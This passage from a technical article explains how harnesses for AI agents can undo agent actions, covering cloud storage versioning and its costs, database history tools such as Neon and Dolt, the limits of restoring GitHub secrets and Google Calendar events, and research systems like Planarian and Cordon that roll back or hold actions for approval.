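Amazon's S3 Files lets programs use a bucket like an ordinary folder. It requires versioning and turns file operations into requests that keep the old data. According to AWS's *Undoing Changes in S3 Files*, `rm` adds a delete marker, an edit adds a version, and a rename copies the object to a new key and puts a delete marker on the old one. A harness therefore doesn't have to predict which files an agent's shell command will change.

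However, changes take a few minutes to reach the bucket. If an agent edits a file three times in quick succession, the bucket may get only the last result. The version from before the first edit is still there, but the user may not be able to return to the result of the second edit.

### The price of 100 full copies

Each S3 version is a complete object, not a record of the differences. If an agent makes 100 edits of 4 KiB to the 4 GB file and uploads it after each, S3 keeps 100 older versions, or about 400 GB. A copy-on-write filesystem would keep about 400 KiB.

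Amazon's list price for standard storage in Northern Virginia was $0.023 per GB a month in September 2026, so those versions add about $9.20 a month. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists $0.000027397 per GiB an hour for standard storage in a single region, or about $8 a month for the same data. Both companies' rates vary by region.

The bill depends on how long the bucket keeps old versions. In an example from AWS, a customer uploads a 4 GB object on the first day of a 31-day month and overwrites it with a 5 GB one on the sixteenth. AWS charges for the old object for the whole month and the new one for 16 days, a total of 6.58 GB-months. If the agent makes its 100 edits every day and the shop deletes old versions after 30 days, the bucket levels off at about 12 TB of old versions, or $276 a month at Amazon's price. Small files add little to the bill, since a thousand versions of a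 2 KB product record take up 2 MB.

Moving old versions to a cheaper storage class can save money, but only if they stay there long enough. Google's archive class costs about a seventeenth as much per hour as standard storage, but Google charges for at least 365 days. A version that the shop deletes a week after uploading it would cost about three times as much in archive storage as in standard.

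### How Google and Azure keep old data

Google Cloud Storage identifies each version by a generation number. It also has a separate setting, soft delete, which keeps removed data for a set period. The two settings overlap, and Google Cloud's *Object Versioning* sets out what happens to the old object in each case:

| Versioning | Soft delete | After an overwrite or an ordinary deletion | After deleting the live object by its generation number |
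|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Gone | Gone |
| Off | On | Soft-deleted | Soft-deleted |
| On | Off | Kept as an older version | Gone |
| On | On | Kept as an older version | Soft-deleted |

The third row matters for a harness that includes the generation number in a deletion to make sure it deletes the object the agent saw. With soft delete off, that request bypasses versioning and destroys the data. The harness should instead send the number as a condition on an ordinary deletion.

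Google recommends soft delete over versioning as protection against permanent loss, partly because soft delete can also cover the deletion of a whole bucket. Versioning is more convenient for undo because a program can read an older version and compare it with the current file. A soft-deleted object must be restored before a program can read it, and restoring it takes a special permission. The 100 edits take up 400 GB under either setting, and Google charges the same storage rate for live, older and soft-deleted data.

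Azure can share unchanged data between versions of an object, which it calls a blob. A program can upload a large blob as a series of blocks and later replace only some of them. Microsoft's *Blob versioning* explains that Azure then bills each unique block once, however many versions contain it. If the 4 GB file consists of 4 MiB blocks and each edit changes only one block, 100 edits add about 400 MB.

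The saving is easy to lose:

- **Uploading the whole file.** The simplest upload request, Put Blob, replaces every block. Azure doesn't check whether two blocks hold the same data, so 100 uploads take up 400 GB.
- **Changing the storage tier.** Once somebody sets a version's tier explicitly, Azure bills that version at its full length, even if it later returns to the original tier. Moving all 100 old versions to a cheaper tier would turn 400 MB of billed data into 400 GB.
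- **Deleting versions with soft delete on.** Azure bills soft-deleted data at full length too. By that rule, deleting the 100 old versions to save money would raise the bill until the soft-delete period ended.

### Settings that lose the version you need

Versioning is off by default in S3, and switching it on doesn't recover data overwritten earlier. Objects already in the bucket keep a version ID of `null`, and S3 saves them like any other version when they are next overwritten. AWS recommends waiting 15 minutes after first switching versioning on before writing to the bucket, so a harness should do this well before the agent's first write.

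Once versioning is on in S3, an administrator can suspend it but can't turn it off. A suspended bucket still contains old versions, which can make new writes look protected when they aren't. Every upload to a suspended bucket gets the version ID `null`, and KodeKloud's *Amazon Simple Storage Service (Amazon S3)*, a set of course notes, says in summary that new uploads overwrite. Suppose version A lists the price at 40 and, after the suspension, an agent writes 35 and then 30. The first write leaves A in place and adds a `null` version. The second replaces that `null` version, so the 35 is lost. Azure behaves similarly after an administrator disables versioning. The harness should therefore check the bucket's current setting, not whether old versions exist.

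Most buckets also need a rule that deletes old versions, because otherwise the versions accumulate indefinitely. In S3, the rule deletes a version a set number of days after it stops being current, and it can keep a chosen number of newer old versions. Such a rule suits objects that change slowly. If it keeps only the ten newest old versions after one day, and an agent edits a file 100 times in an hour, the rule deletes 90 of the 100 old versions the next day, including the one from before the agent started.

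AWS advises switching off expiry rules before starting a recovery, so that they don't delete versions while it is running. If a bucket already has a rule that deletes current objects after a certain age, that rule only adds delete markers once versioning is on, and the bucket keeps growing until somebody adds a rule for old versions.

Keeping too many versions of an object can also slow requests. AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning* recommends fewer than 100,000 versions per object and warns that S3 slows down requests to a bucket when an object has millions. Microsoft recommends fewer than 1,000 because listing blobs takes longer as versions accumulate. A faulty agent that overwrites the same key once a minute would exceed Microsoft's figure in about 17 hours and AWS's in about 69 days.

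#### Who can delete the old versions

An agent that can overwrite an object doesn't need permission to delete its old versions. In Azure, a Storage Blob Data Contributor can delete the current version, but only a Storage Blob Data Owner can delete older ones. In S3, AWS recommends denying three permissions to anyone who doesn't need them: deleting a version, changing the bucket's versioning setting and changing its expiry rules. The expiry rules matter because an agent that can't delete versions could still set them to expire after one day, which would have much the same effect.

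In S3, administrators can also require a second form of authentication to delete a version, or use Object Lock, which blocks permanent deletion until a set period ends. Azure's versioning doesn't protect against the deletion of a whole container or storage account, so an agent shouldn't have permission to delete those either.

These protections also make deliberate erasure harder. To erase a customer's file, somebody with permission has to delete each version by its ID, and under Object Lock they may have to wait.

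### Restoring several objects together

S3 assigns version IDs to each key separately, so no single ID identifies the state of a whole bucket. Suppose an agent uploads a new `prices.csv` at 14:00:00 and a matching `index.json` at 14:00:03. Restoring the bucket to 14:00:01 would combine the new prices with the old index. The harness should therefore record the versions from one task as a group and restore them together.

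Without such a record, an administrator can use the Rollback Tool for Amazon S3, an open-source sample from AWS. The administrator gives the tool a time and, if needed, a folder, and it finds the objects that have changed since then. In AWS's example, a user renames a folder of 500 files. To undo this, the tool puts delete markers on the 500 new copies and removes the markers from the 500 originals. Renaming the folder back would instead store another 500 copies.

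AWS says the tool makes 10 million changes in under an hour. Listing the bucket's contents first can take longer. The tool can start in under 15 minutes if Amazon's live inventory was already switched on, but an ordinary inventory report can take up to 48 hours. At the rates in AWS's *Amazon S3*, a batch job costs $0.25 plus $1 per million objects, so removing 10,000 delete markers costs about $0.26, excluding any charges for the inventory and the analysis.

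The tool selects changes by time and location, not by who made them. If a colleague uploaded a file to the same folder after the agent's mistake, the rollback hides that file too, although its version stays in the bucket. The tool also works to the nearest second, so it can't separate two writes made within the same second. A harness that keeps its own log of version IDs can restore just the agent's objects.

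A restore doesn't change all the objects back at once. S3 doesn't guarantee the order of its batch copies, and a program that reads the bucket partway through will get a mixture of old and new files. It is safer to pause such programs until the restore is complete.

### Databases that keep their history

Some databases keep enough history to reconstruct an earlier state of their rows, as versioned buckets do for objects, so the harness doesn't have to save the rows before the agent writes. They also make it easier to match versions than versioned buckets do, because they can return every table to the same moment.

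**Point-in-time recovery** is the oldest of these methods. In PostgreSQL, an administrator keeps an occasional full backup and every log file written since. To recover the prices from just before an agent's write at 10:00:03, the administrator restores the last backup to a separate server and replays the log up to that moment. This takes longer when more log has built up since the backup. Some hosting services automate the process. Amazon's Aurora keeps the data needed for restores for up to 35 days at no extra cost, according to AWS's *Articles tagged with Backup & Recovery*.

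The recovered copy contains everything on the server as it was at 10:00:03. If customers have placed 50 orders since then, the copy is missing them, so it is usually better to leave the live database running, look up the old price in the recovered copy and write back only that price.

Neon, a hosted PostgreSQL service, makes the separate copy much faster. It keeps old versions of the database's pages and can create a branch, which is a new copy-on-write database that starts from a chosen moment. The harness can create a branch from just before the agent's write and read the old price there, as long as Neon's retained history still covers that moment. Neon can also restore the live branch to an earlier moment. This removes the 50 orders along with the agent's change, but Neon keeps the state from before the restore as another branch, so the orders can be recovered.

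An agent could also work on a branch from the start, leaving the live data alone until a person has checked the result. But Neon doesn't merge rows from one branch into another, so someone has to run the approved changes again on the live database. Customers keep ordering in the meantime, so the changes may have a different effect there.

**Dolt** is a database that versions tables in the way Git versions files. A query can ask for an earlier state directly:

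`SELECT price FROM products AS OF 'HEAD~1' WHERE id = 7;`

This returns the product's price as of the commit before the latest one. Dolt can also reverse a single earlier commit and keep the later ones. If the agent lowers a price in one commit and a colleague corrects the same product's weight in the next, reverting the agent's commit restores the price and keeps the new weight, because Dolt compares individual cells rather than whole rows. If the colleague has since changed the price too, the changes conflict and somebody has to choose which price to keep.

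| Restore | What returns to its old state | Orders placed since |
|---|---|---|
| Point-in-time recovery | Every database on the server | Missing from the recovered copy |
| Neon, restoring the live branch | Every database on the branch | Missing, but kept on another branch |
| Dolt, resetting to an earlier commit | Every table on the branch | Missing from the branch |
| Dolt, reverting the agent's commit | The cells that the commit changed | Kept |

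Reverting works this neatly only if the commit contains just the agent's changes. By default, an ordinary SQL commit saves data in Dolt without creating an entry in its version history. The harness has to create that entry separately, and if it commits all pending changes on a shared branch, the entry includes anything a colleague has changed since the last one. Reverting it would then undo the colleague's work too. To avoid this, the harness can use Dolt's branches to give the agent its own branch and merge it afterwards.

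## What can be saved when a remote service shows only part of its state?

A versioned bucket keeps old data and lets a program read it back. Many online services that agents use, such as calendars, email and code hosting, don't do this for every change. A harness can save only what a service's API returns, and can restore only what the API accepts. If the API doesn't return a field, or doesn't accept it when the harness writes it back, the undo will be incomplete.

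### What a service may leave out

Some remote services let a program write a value but never read it back. GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for software projects, stores the passwords and access tokens those jobs need as "secrets". When a program requests an organisation's secret, GitHub returns its name, dates and the setting that controls which repositories can use it, but not its value. The same API lets a program overwrite the value. If an agent replaces a working token with a wrong one, the harness has no old value to restore. GitHub's reply to the write shows only whether the secret already existed, with status 201 for a new secret and 204 for an update. The user has to find the old token elsewhere, such as in a password manager, or get a new one from the service that issued it.

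The harness can still save the list of repositories that may use the secret, because GitHub returns that list and accepts a new one. But the list comes in pages of 30 entries by default and 100 at most, so saving 250 repositories takes at least three requests. If the harness saves only the first 30 and later writes them back, the other 220 lose access, because the request replaces the whole list. GitHub's reply also gives the total number of entries, so the harness can check that it has them all.

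GitHub documents no way to make either of these writes conditional on the secret's version. If a colleague changes the secret just before the agent does, GitHub still accepts the agent's write. The harness can check whether the secret's last-updated time has changed before writing, but the secret could still change in the short gap between the check and the write.

Google Calendar also lets programs read an event's creation time but not set it, according to Google's API reference *Events*. A recreated event therefore has a new creation time, even if the harness saved the old one. Many services also don't let programs set a record's identifier, which causes more trouble because other programs may use the identifier to find the record.

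Permissions hide some fields. Only the person who created an event can see its `source`, a link to the email or web page it came from. If the harness uses an assistant's account, the reply probably looks the same as if the field were empty, so the harness can't detect that anything is missing. Its developer has to know about the field in advance.

A write can also have effects outside the record. Adding an out-of-office event can make Calendar decline every meeting that overlaps with it. Deleting the event later frees the time, but the organisers of those meetings may already have seen the refusals.

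### Deleting a calendar event with guests

Suppose a shop manager has organised a supplier meeting for Thursday at 10:00, with 12 guests, a booked room and a video call. Nine guests have accepted, one has declined with a comment, and two haven't replied. An agent tidying the calendar mistakes the meeting for a duplicate and deletes it.

Google Calendar sends an empty reply after a successful deletion, according to the deletion instructions in Google's *Events*, so the harness has to read the event first to save its contents. The calendar tool from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, deletes the event without reading it and returns only "Event deleted". A harness that logs only the tool's calls and replies would have the event's identifier but none of its contents.

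With the manager's account, the harness can read almost everything before the deletion. It can restore rather less by creating a new event from the saved copy:

| Part of the event | Can the harness read it first? | What a new event brings back |
|---|---|---|
| Title, description, place and time | Yes | All of it |
| Guest list | Yes, but it must check that the reply is complete | The same guests, invited again |
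| Guests' replies and comments | Yes | Copies that the guests haven't confirmed |
| Room | Yes | A new booking, if the room is still free |
| Video call and attachments | Yes | The saved details, if the harness sends the right settings |
| Identifier | Yes | Usually a new one |
| Creation time | Yes | The time of the new event |
| The manager's reminders | Yes | The same reminders |
| The guests' own reminders | No | Nothing |
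| Cancellation emails already sent | No | Nothing |

A program has to set `conferenceDataVersion` to 1 to save video call details and `supportsAttachments` to true to save attachments. These settings are easy to miss, and a harness that writes back the whole saved event without them may restore a meeting with no link to join.

#### Guests' replies

Google recommends marking guests on a new event as not having replied, although the API lets a program fill in each guest's reply, so the harness could mark the same nine guests as having accepted. Following the recommendation is also safer here, because a guest who saw the cancellation may have made other plans. The harness can give the manager the old replies separately to show who was likely to come.

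A guest may also reply between the harness's read and the deletion. Google doesn't list a version condition among the deletion parameters, so the saved copy may lack the latest reply.

#### The old identifier

A program can choose an event's identifier when it creates the event, but it probably can't reuse a deleted event's identifier immediately. Google keeps a deleted event for some time with the status "cancelled", and according to Google's *Handle API errors*, a request to create an event with an existing identifier fails with error 409. Google suggests updating the existing event instead.

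Updating the cancelled event may also be the better way to undo the deletion. Google says the event keeps its details on the organiser's calendar "so that they can be restored (undeleted)", and a program can change the status field. The harness could try setting the status back to "confirmed", which should keep the old identifier. A developer should test this on a spare event first, because Google doesn't specify the request or what happens to the guests. The harness still needs its own copy, because cancelled events eventually disappear. On other people's calendars, Google guarantees only that the identifier remains.

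#### Notifications

The harness can set `sendUpdates` to `none` so that Google sends no notifications about the deletion. It should not rely on the older setting, `sendNotifications`, because Google warns that some emails may still go out when it is off.

If the agent deletes a meeting without notifying the guests, a mistaken deletion is easier to reverse before anyone notices. But if the deletion was correct, the meeting vanishes from the guests' calendars without explanation. It is usually better to hold back the whole deletion until the manager confirms it.

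#### Events that are harder to recreate

Google Calendar can create an event from a Gmail message, such as a flight booking, but a program can't create events of that type. To restore one, the harness could only add an ordinary event with the same text.

To restore a repeating event, the harness has to save both the rule for the series and any exceptions to it. Suppose the supplier meeting takes place every Thursday, but the manager has moved next week's to Wednesday. Calendar stores the moved meeting as an exception with its own identifier. If the harness saves only the rule, the recreated series puts next week's meeting back on Thursday.

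### Google's own restore

Google Calendar has a trash folder, which Google's *Delete an event* describes. Restoring from it avoids some of these problems but not all of them:

| | New event from the harness's copy | Restore from Google's trash |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | A program with permission to add events | A person with edit access, on a computer |
| How long it works | As long as the harness keeps the copy | 30 days |
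| Guests' replies | Guests should reply again | Guests have to reply again |
| Room | The harness has to book it again | Calendar crosses it out if it is no longer available |
| "This and following events" in a series | Possible if the harness saved the series | Not possible |

The last row gives the strongest reason to save a copy even though Google has a trash folder. If an agent uses that option to delete all the remaining meetings in a series, they never reach the trash. Anyone with edit access can also empty the trash before the 30 days are over.

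An agent's tool may offer less than the service behind it. Macro's *DeleteCalendarEvent* describes a tool that deletes Google Calendar events and tells the agent to confirm with the user first because the deletion "cannot be undone". Asking first is sensible, especially since the tool deletes a whole series by default. But an agent that relies on this description may tell the user that a meeting is gone when it is still in the trash.

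### How Planarian restores local and remote state together

A restored meeting can still conflict with the agent's local files, such as a plan that lists Thursday at 10:00 as free. Planarian, the rollback system by Guo and colleagues described earlier, restores both the meeting and the files. It waits for running commands and service calls to finish, then takes a snapshot of the sandbox. While the sandbox is still frozen, Planarian records the current position in the log of service calls, without copying data from the service. It marks the snapshot as usable only if both steps succeeded.

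Suppose Planarian takes a snapshot after service call 7. Call 8 lowers a product's price from 40 to 35, call 9 lowers it from 35 to 30, and the agent writes 30 in a local report. To roll back, Planarian stops the sandbox and applies the compensating actions, newest first. Undoing call 9 returns the price to 35, and undoing call 8 returns it to 40. In the opposite order, the price would end at 35. Planarian then restores the files and restarts the saved processes.

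The agent's conversation continues from where it was after the state is restored, so Planarian gives the harness a description of the restored state and of what happened on earlier attempts. The harness adds this description to the conversation. Without it, the agent might assume that the price is still 30 or repeat the same mistake.

Planarian's proxy rejects requests it can't make reversible, which for the prototype means anything other than SQL. Guo and colleagues mention that a user might want to undo wrong calendar updates, but a version for calendars would need its own rules for each type of request, and it still couldn't recall a sent email.

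Planarian can also copy a sandbox so that an agent can try two solutions in parallel, but both copies would normally use the same database. So Planarian blocks the new copy from using the database unless the database can make a separate branch, as Neon and Dolt can.

#### When other people use the same service

Planarian's guarantee depends on nobody else affecting the part of the service that the agent reads and changes. That may be true of a test database set up for one agent, but it isn't true of a shared calendar, where guests can reply at any time, or a shop's live database.

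Three things can go wrong if somebody else makes changes:

- **The rollback erases their work.** If a colleague raises the price from 30 to 45, the rollback still returns it to 40. Planarian records the keys of the rows a write changed but not their new values, so it lacks the information to notice the 45.
- **The files and the database no longer match.** If a colleague adds a product after the snapshot, the product stays in the database because it isn't in the agent's log. The restored local catalogue doesn't include it.
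- **A compensating action may fail or delete too much.** Suppose the agent adds a customer and a colleague then records an order for that customer. To undo the addition, Planarian has to delete the customer. Depending on the database's rules, the database either refuses or deletes the order too.

These problems are inferred from how the log works, not observed in a test. A proxy for a shared service should save the new values too, and stop the rollback if the service's current values no longer match them.

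### Holding an action back until someone approves it

A harness can hold an email before it goes out, which is useful because nobody can reliably recall one afterwards. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a whole task. The system makes file changes in a separate copy of the workspace and puts outgoing messages and API calls in an "outbox". When the task ends, it checks everything together and either applies the changes and releases the outbox, or discards both.

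Checking a whole task can reveal a problem that checking each step separately would miss. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain an access key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each step is reasonable, but the message may leak the key. Cordon records which earlier results each step used, so it can trace the message back to the logs.

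The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows with a risky action. An unprotected agent carried out the action in all 45. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows contained the kinds of risk that Cordon looks for, so the result doesn't show how it would handle other risks.

When every action needed approval, the average task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55. The researchers' figures imply that the agent spent about 12 of the 31.35 seconds waiting for approval. A manager in a meeting could easily take an hour to respond.

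A long wait for approval can also make the before-image out of date. If the harness saves the supplier meeting when the agent requests the deletion, and the manager approves it an hour later, the saved copy may be missing replies that the last two guests sent in the meantime. The harness should save the event again just before it releases the deletion.

#### What the agent can't do while it waits

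The agent can't use a result that doesn't exist yet, so if it needs to email the link to a new video call, it has to wait until someone approves the call. Lyu and colleagues make a similar argument about live systems. An agent repairing a cluster has to see what each command does before choosing the next one, so the harness can't hold all the commands until the end.

The agent may also forget that an action is still pending. miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, gives the example of an agent that sends a follow-up to an email still waiting for review. The harness can reduce this risk by marking the action as pending in its reply, though the agent then has to plan for the user possibly rejecting the action.

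Grouping requests makes approval less of a burden. Gyawali and colleagues suggest that when a script reaches an API call, the shell should skip it and run any code that doesn't need its result. The shell would ask the user only when nothing else can run. They expect this to cut the prompts for a data-analysis script from four to one. miclchen estimates that a person could review 20 routine actions in two to five minutes, but that figure is a guess.

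#### After release

Cordon can't undo a message after releasing it, so it keeps a record that lets someone follow up, for instance with a correction. If Cordon crashes while sending, it doesn't send the message again unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. This avoids duplicate emails or payments, but someone may have to find out whether the first attempt succeeded.

Cordon also has to detect an action before it can hold it back. It either blocks unsupported tools or records that they bypassed its protection. But if a seemingly harmless plugin sends an email on its own, the email may never reach the outbox.

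#### Waiting for other agents

CoAgent also delays calls to tools marked as unrecoverable, but it waits for all agents earlier in its fixed order to commit, not for a person's approval. It then notifies the waiting agent that it can go ahead.

Suppose one agent is correcting prices and a later one wants to email the price list to customers. The second agent has to wait, and CoAgent notifies it if a price it has read changes. It can then update the list before sending it. Other work continues in parallel, and nobody has to approve anything.

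This prevents mistakes caused by agents acting in the wrong order, but it doesn't check whether the email is right. The first agent in the order never waits, and neither does an agent working alone. For a single agent that might email the wrong customer, a harness needs an approval step like Cordon's.

### Undo operations supplied by the service

The service often has the data the harness can't read. Gyawali and colleagues therefore propose that services offer an undo operation for each ordinary operation. The reply to a call would include an "undo context" with the information needed to start the undo and any limits on it, such as a deadline.

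A service that calls others would combine their limits on undoing an action. Suppose an agent books a trip through a travel site, and the airline allows cancellation for 24 hours and the hotel for 48. The site would return a deadline of 24 hours, because after that it can't undo the whole trip. The agent could still cancel the hotel on the second day, so the site would ideally return the separate deadlines too.

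This could restore state that no client can restore. GitHub could put back an old secret without showing it to the harness. Google could restore a meeting with its old identifier and the guests' earlier replies. The harness also wouldn't have to predict everything a call changes, since the service's developers are better placed to know.

However, those developers would have to write and maintain all the undo operations, and the service would have to store the old data until the deadline. Gyawali and colleagues expect some operations to have no undo, and others to reverse an action but not the payment for it. An undo also can't make people forget an email they have read. The researchers proposed the idea in 2025 and have not built it. Until services offer something like it, a harness has to rely on whatever restore functions those services already have.

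### Choosing a response

A service can offer different options for different types of request, so the harness has to choose for each type. It can also combine approaches. For the supplier meeting, it could hold the deletion until the manager approves it, save the event just before sending the deletion, and use Google's restore if the manager later regrets the decision.

Approval doesn't make an action reversible. The old value of a GitHub secret is just as hard to recover after an approved overwrite, so the harness should block the overwrite until the user confirms that a copy exists elsewhere or that nobody needs the old value.

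| What the service exposes | Response available | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| It returns every old value, accepts them all back and checks versions | Full capture | A product's price in a service that checks ETags | The change may have effects outside the record |
| It returns and accepts every value but doesn't check versions | Full capture, with a risk of a race | The list of repositories that may use a GitHub secret | Somebody may change the value between the read and the write |
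| It hides some values or won't accept them back | Partial capture, with a warning about what is missing | A calendar event with guests | The restored record may have a new identifier and no confirmed replies |
| It has an operation that reverses the change | Compensation | Restoring an event from Google's trash | The operation may have a deadline or restore only part of the state |
| It can't reverse the action, but the agent can continue without the result | Delay until someone approves | Sending an email | The person may approve a mistake |
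| It hides the old value and can't restore it | Refusal, unless the user has a copy or doesn't need the old value | Overwriting a GitHub secret | The user's copy may be out of date |
| It can't reverse the action, and the agent needs the result at once | Refusal, or a pause while the user decides | Making a payment to get a booking number | The task may stop until the user replies |
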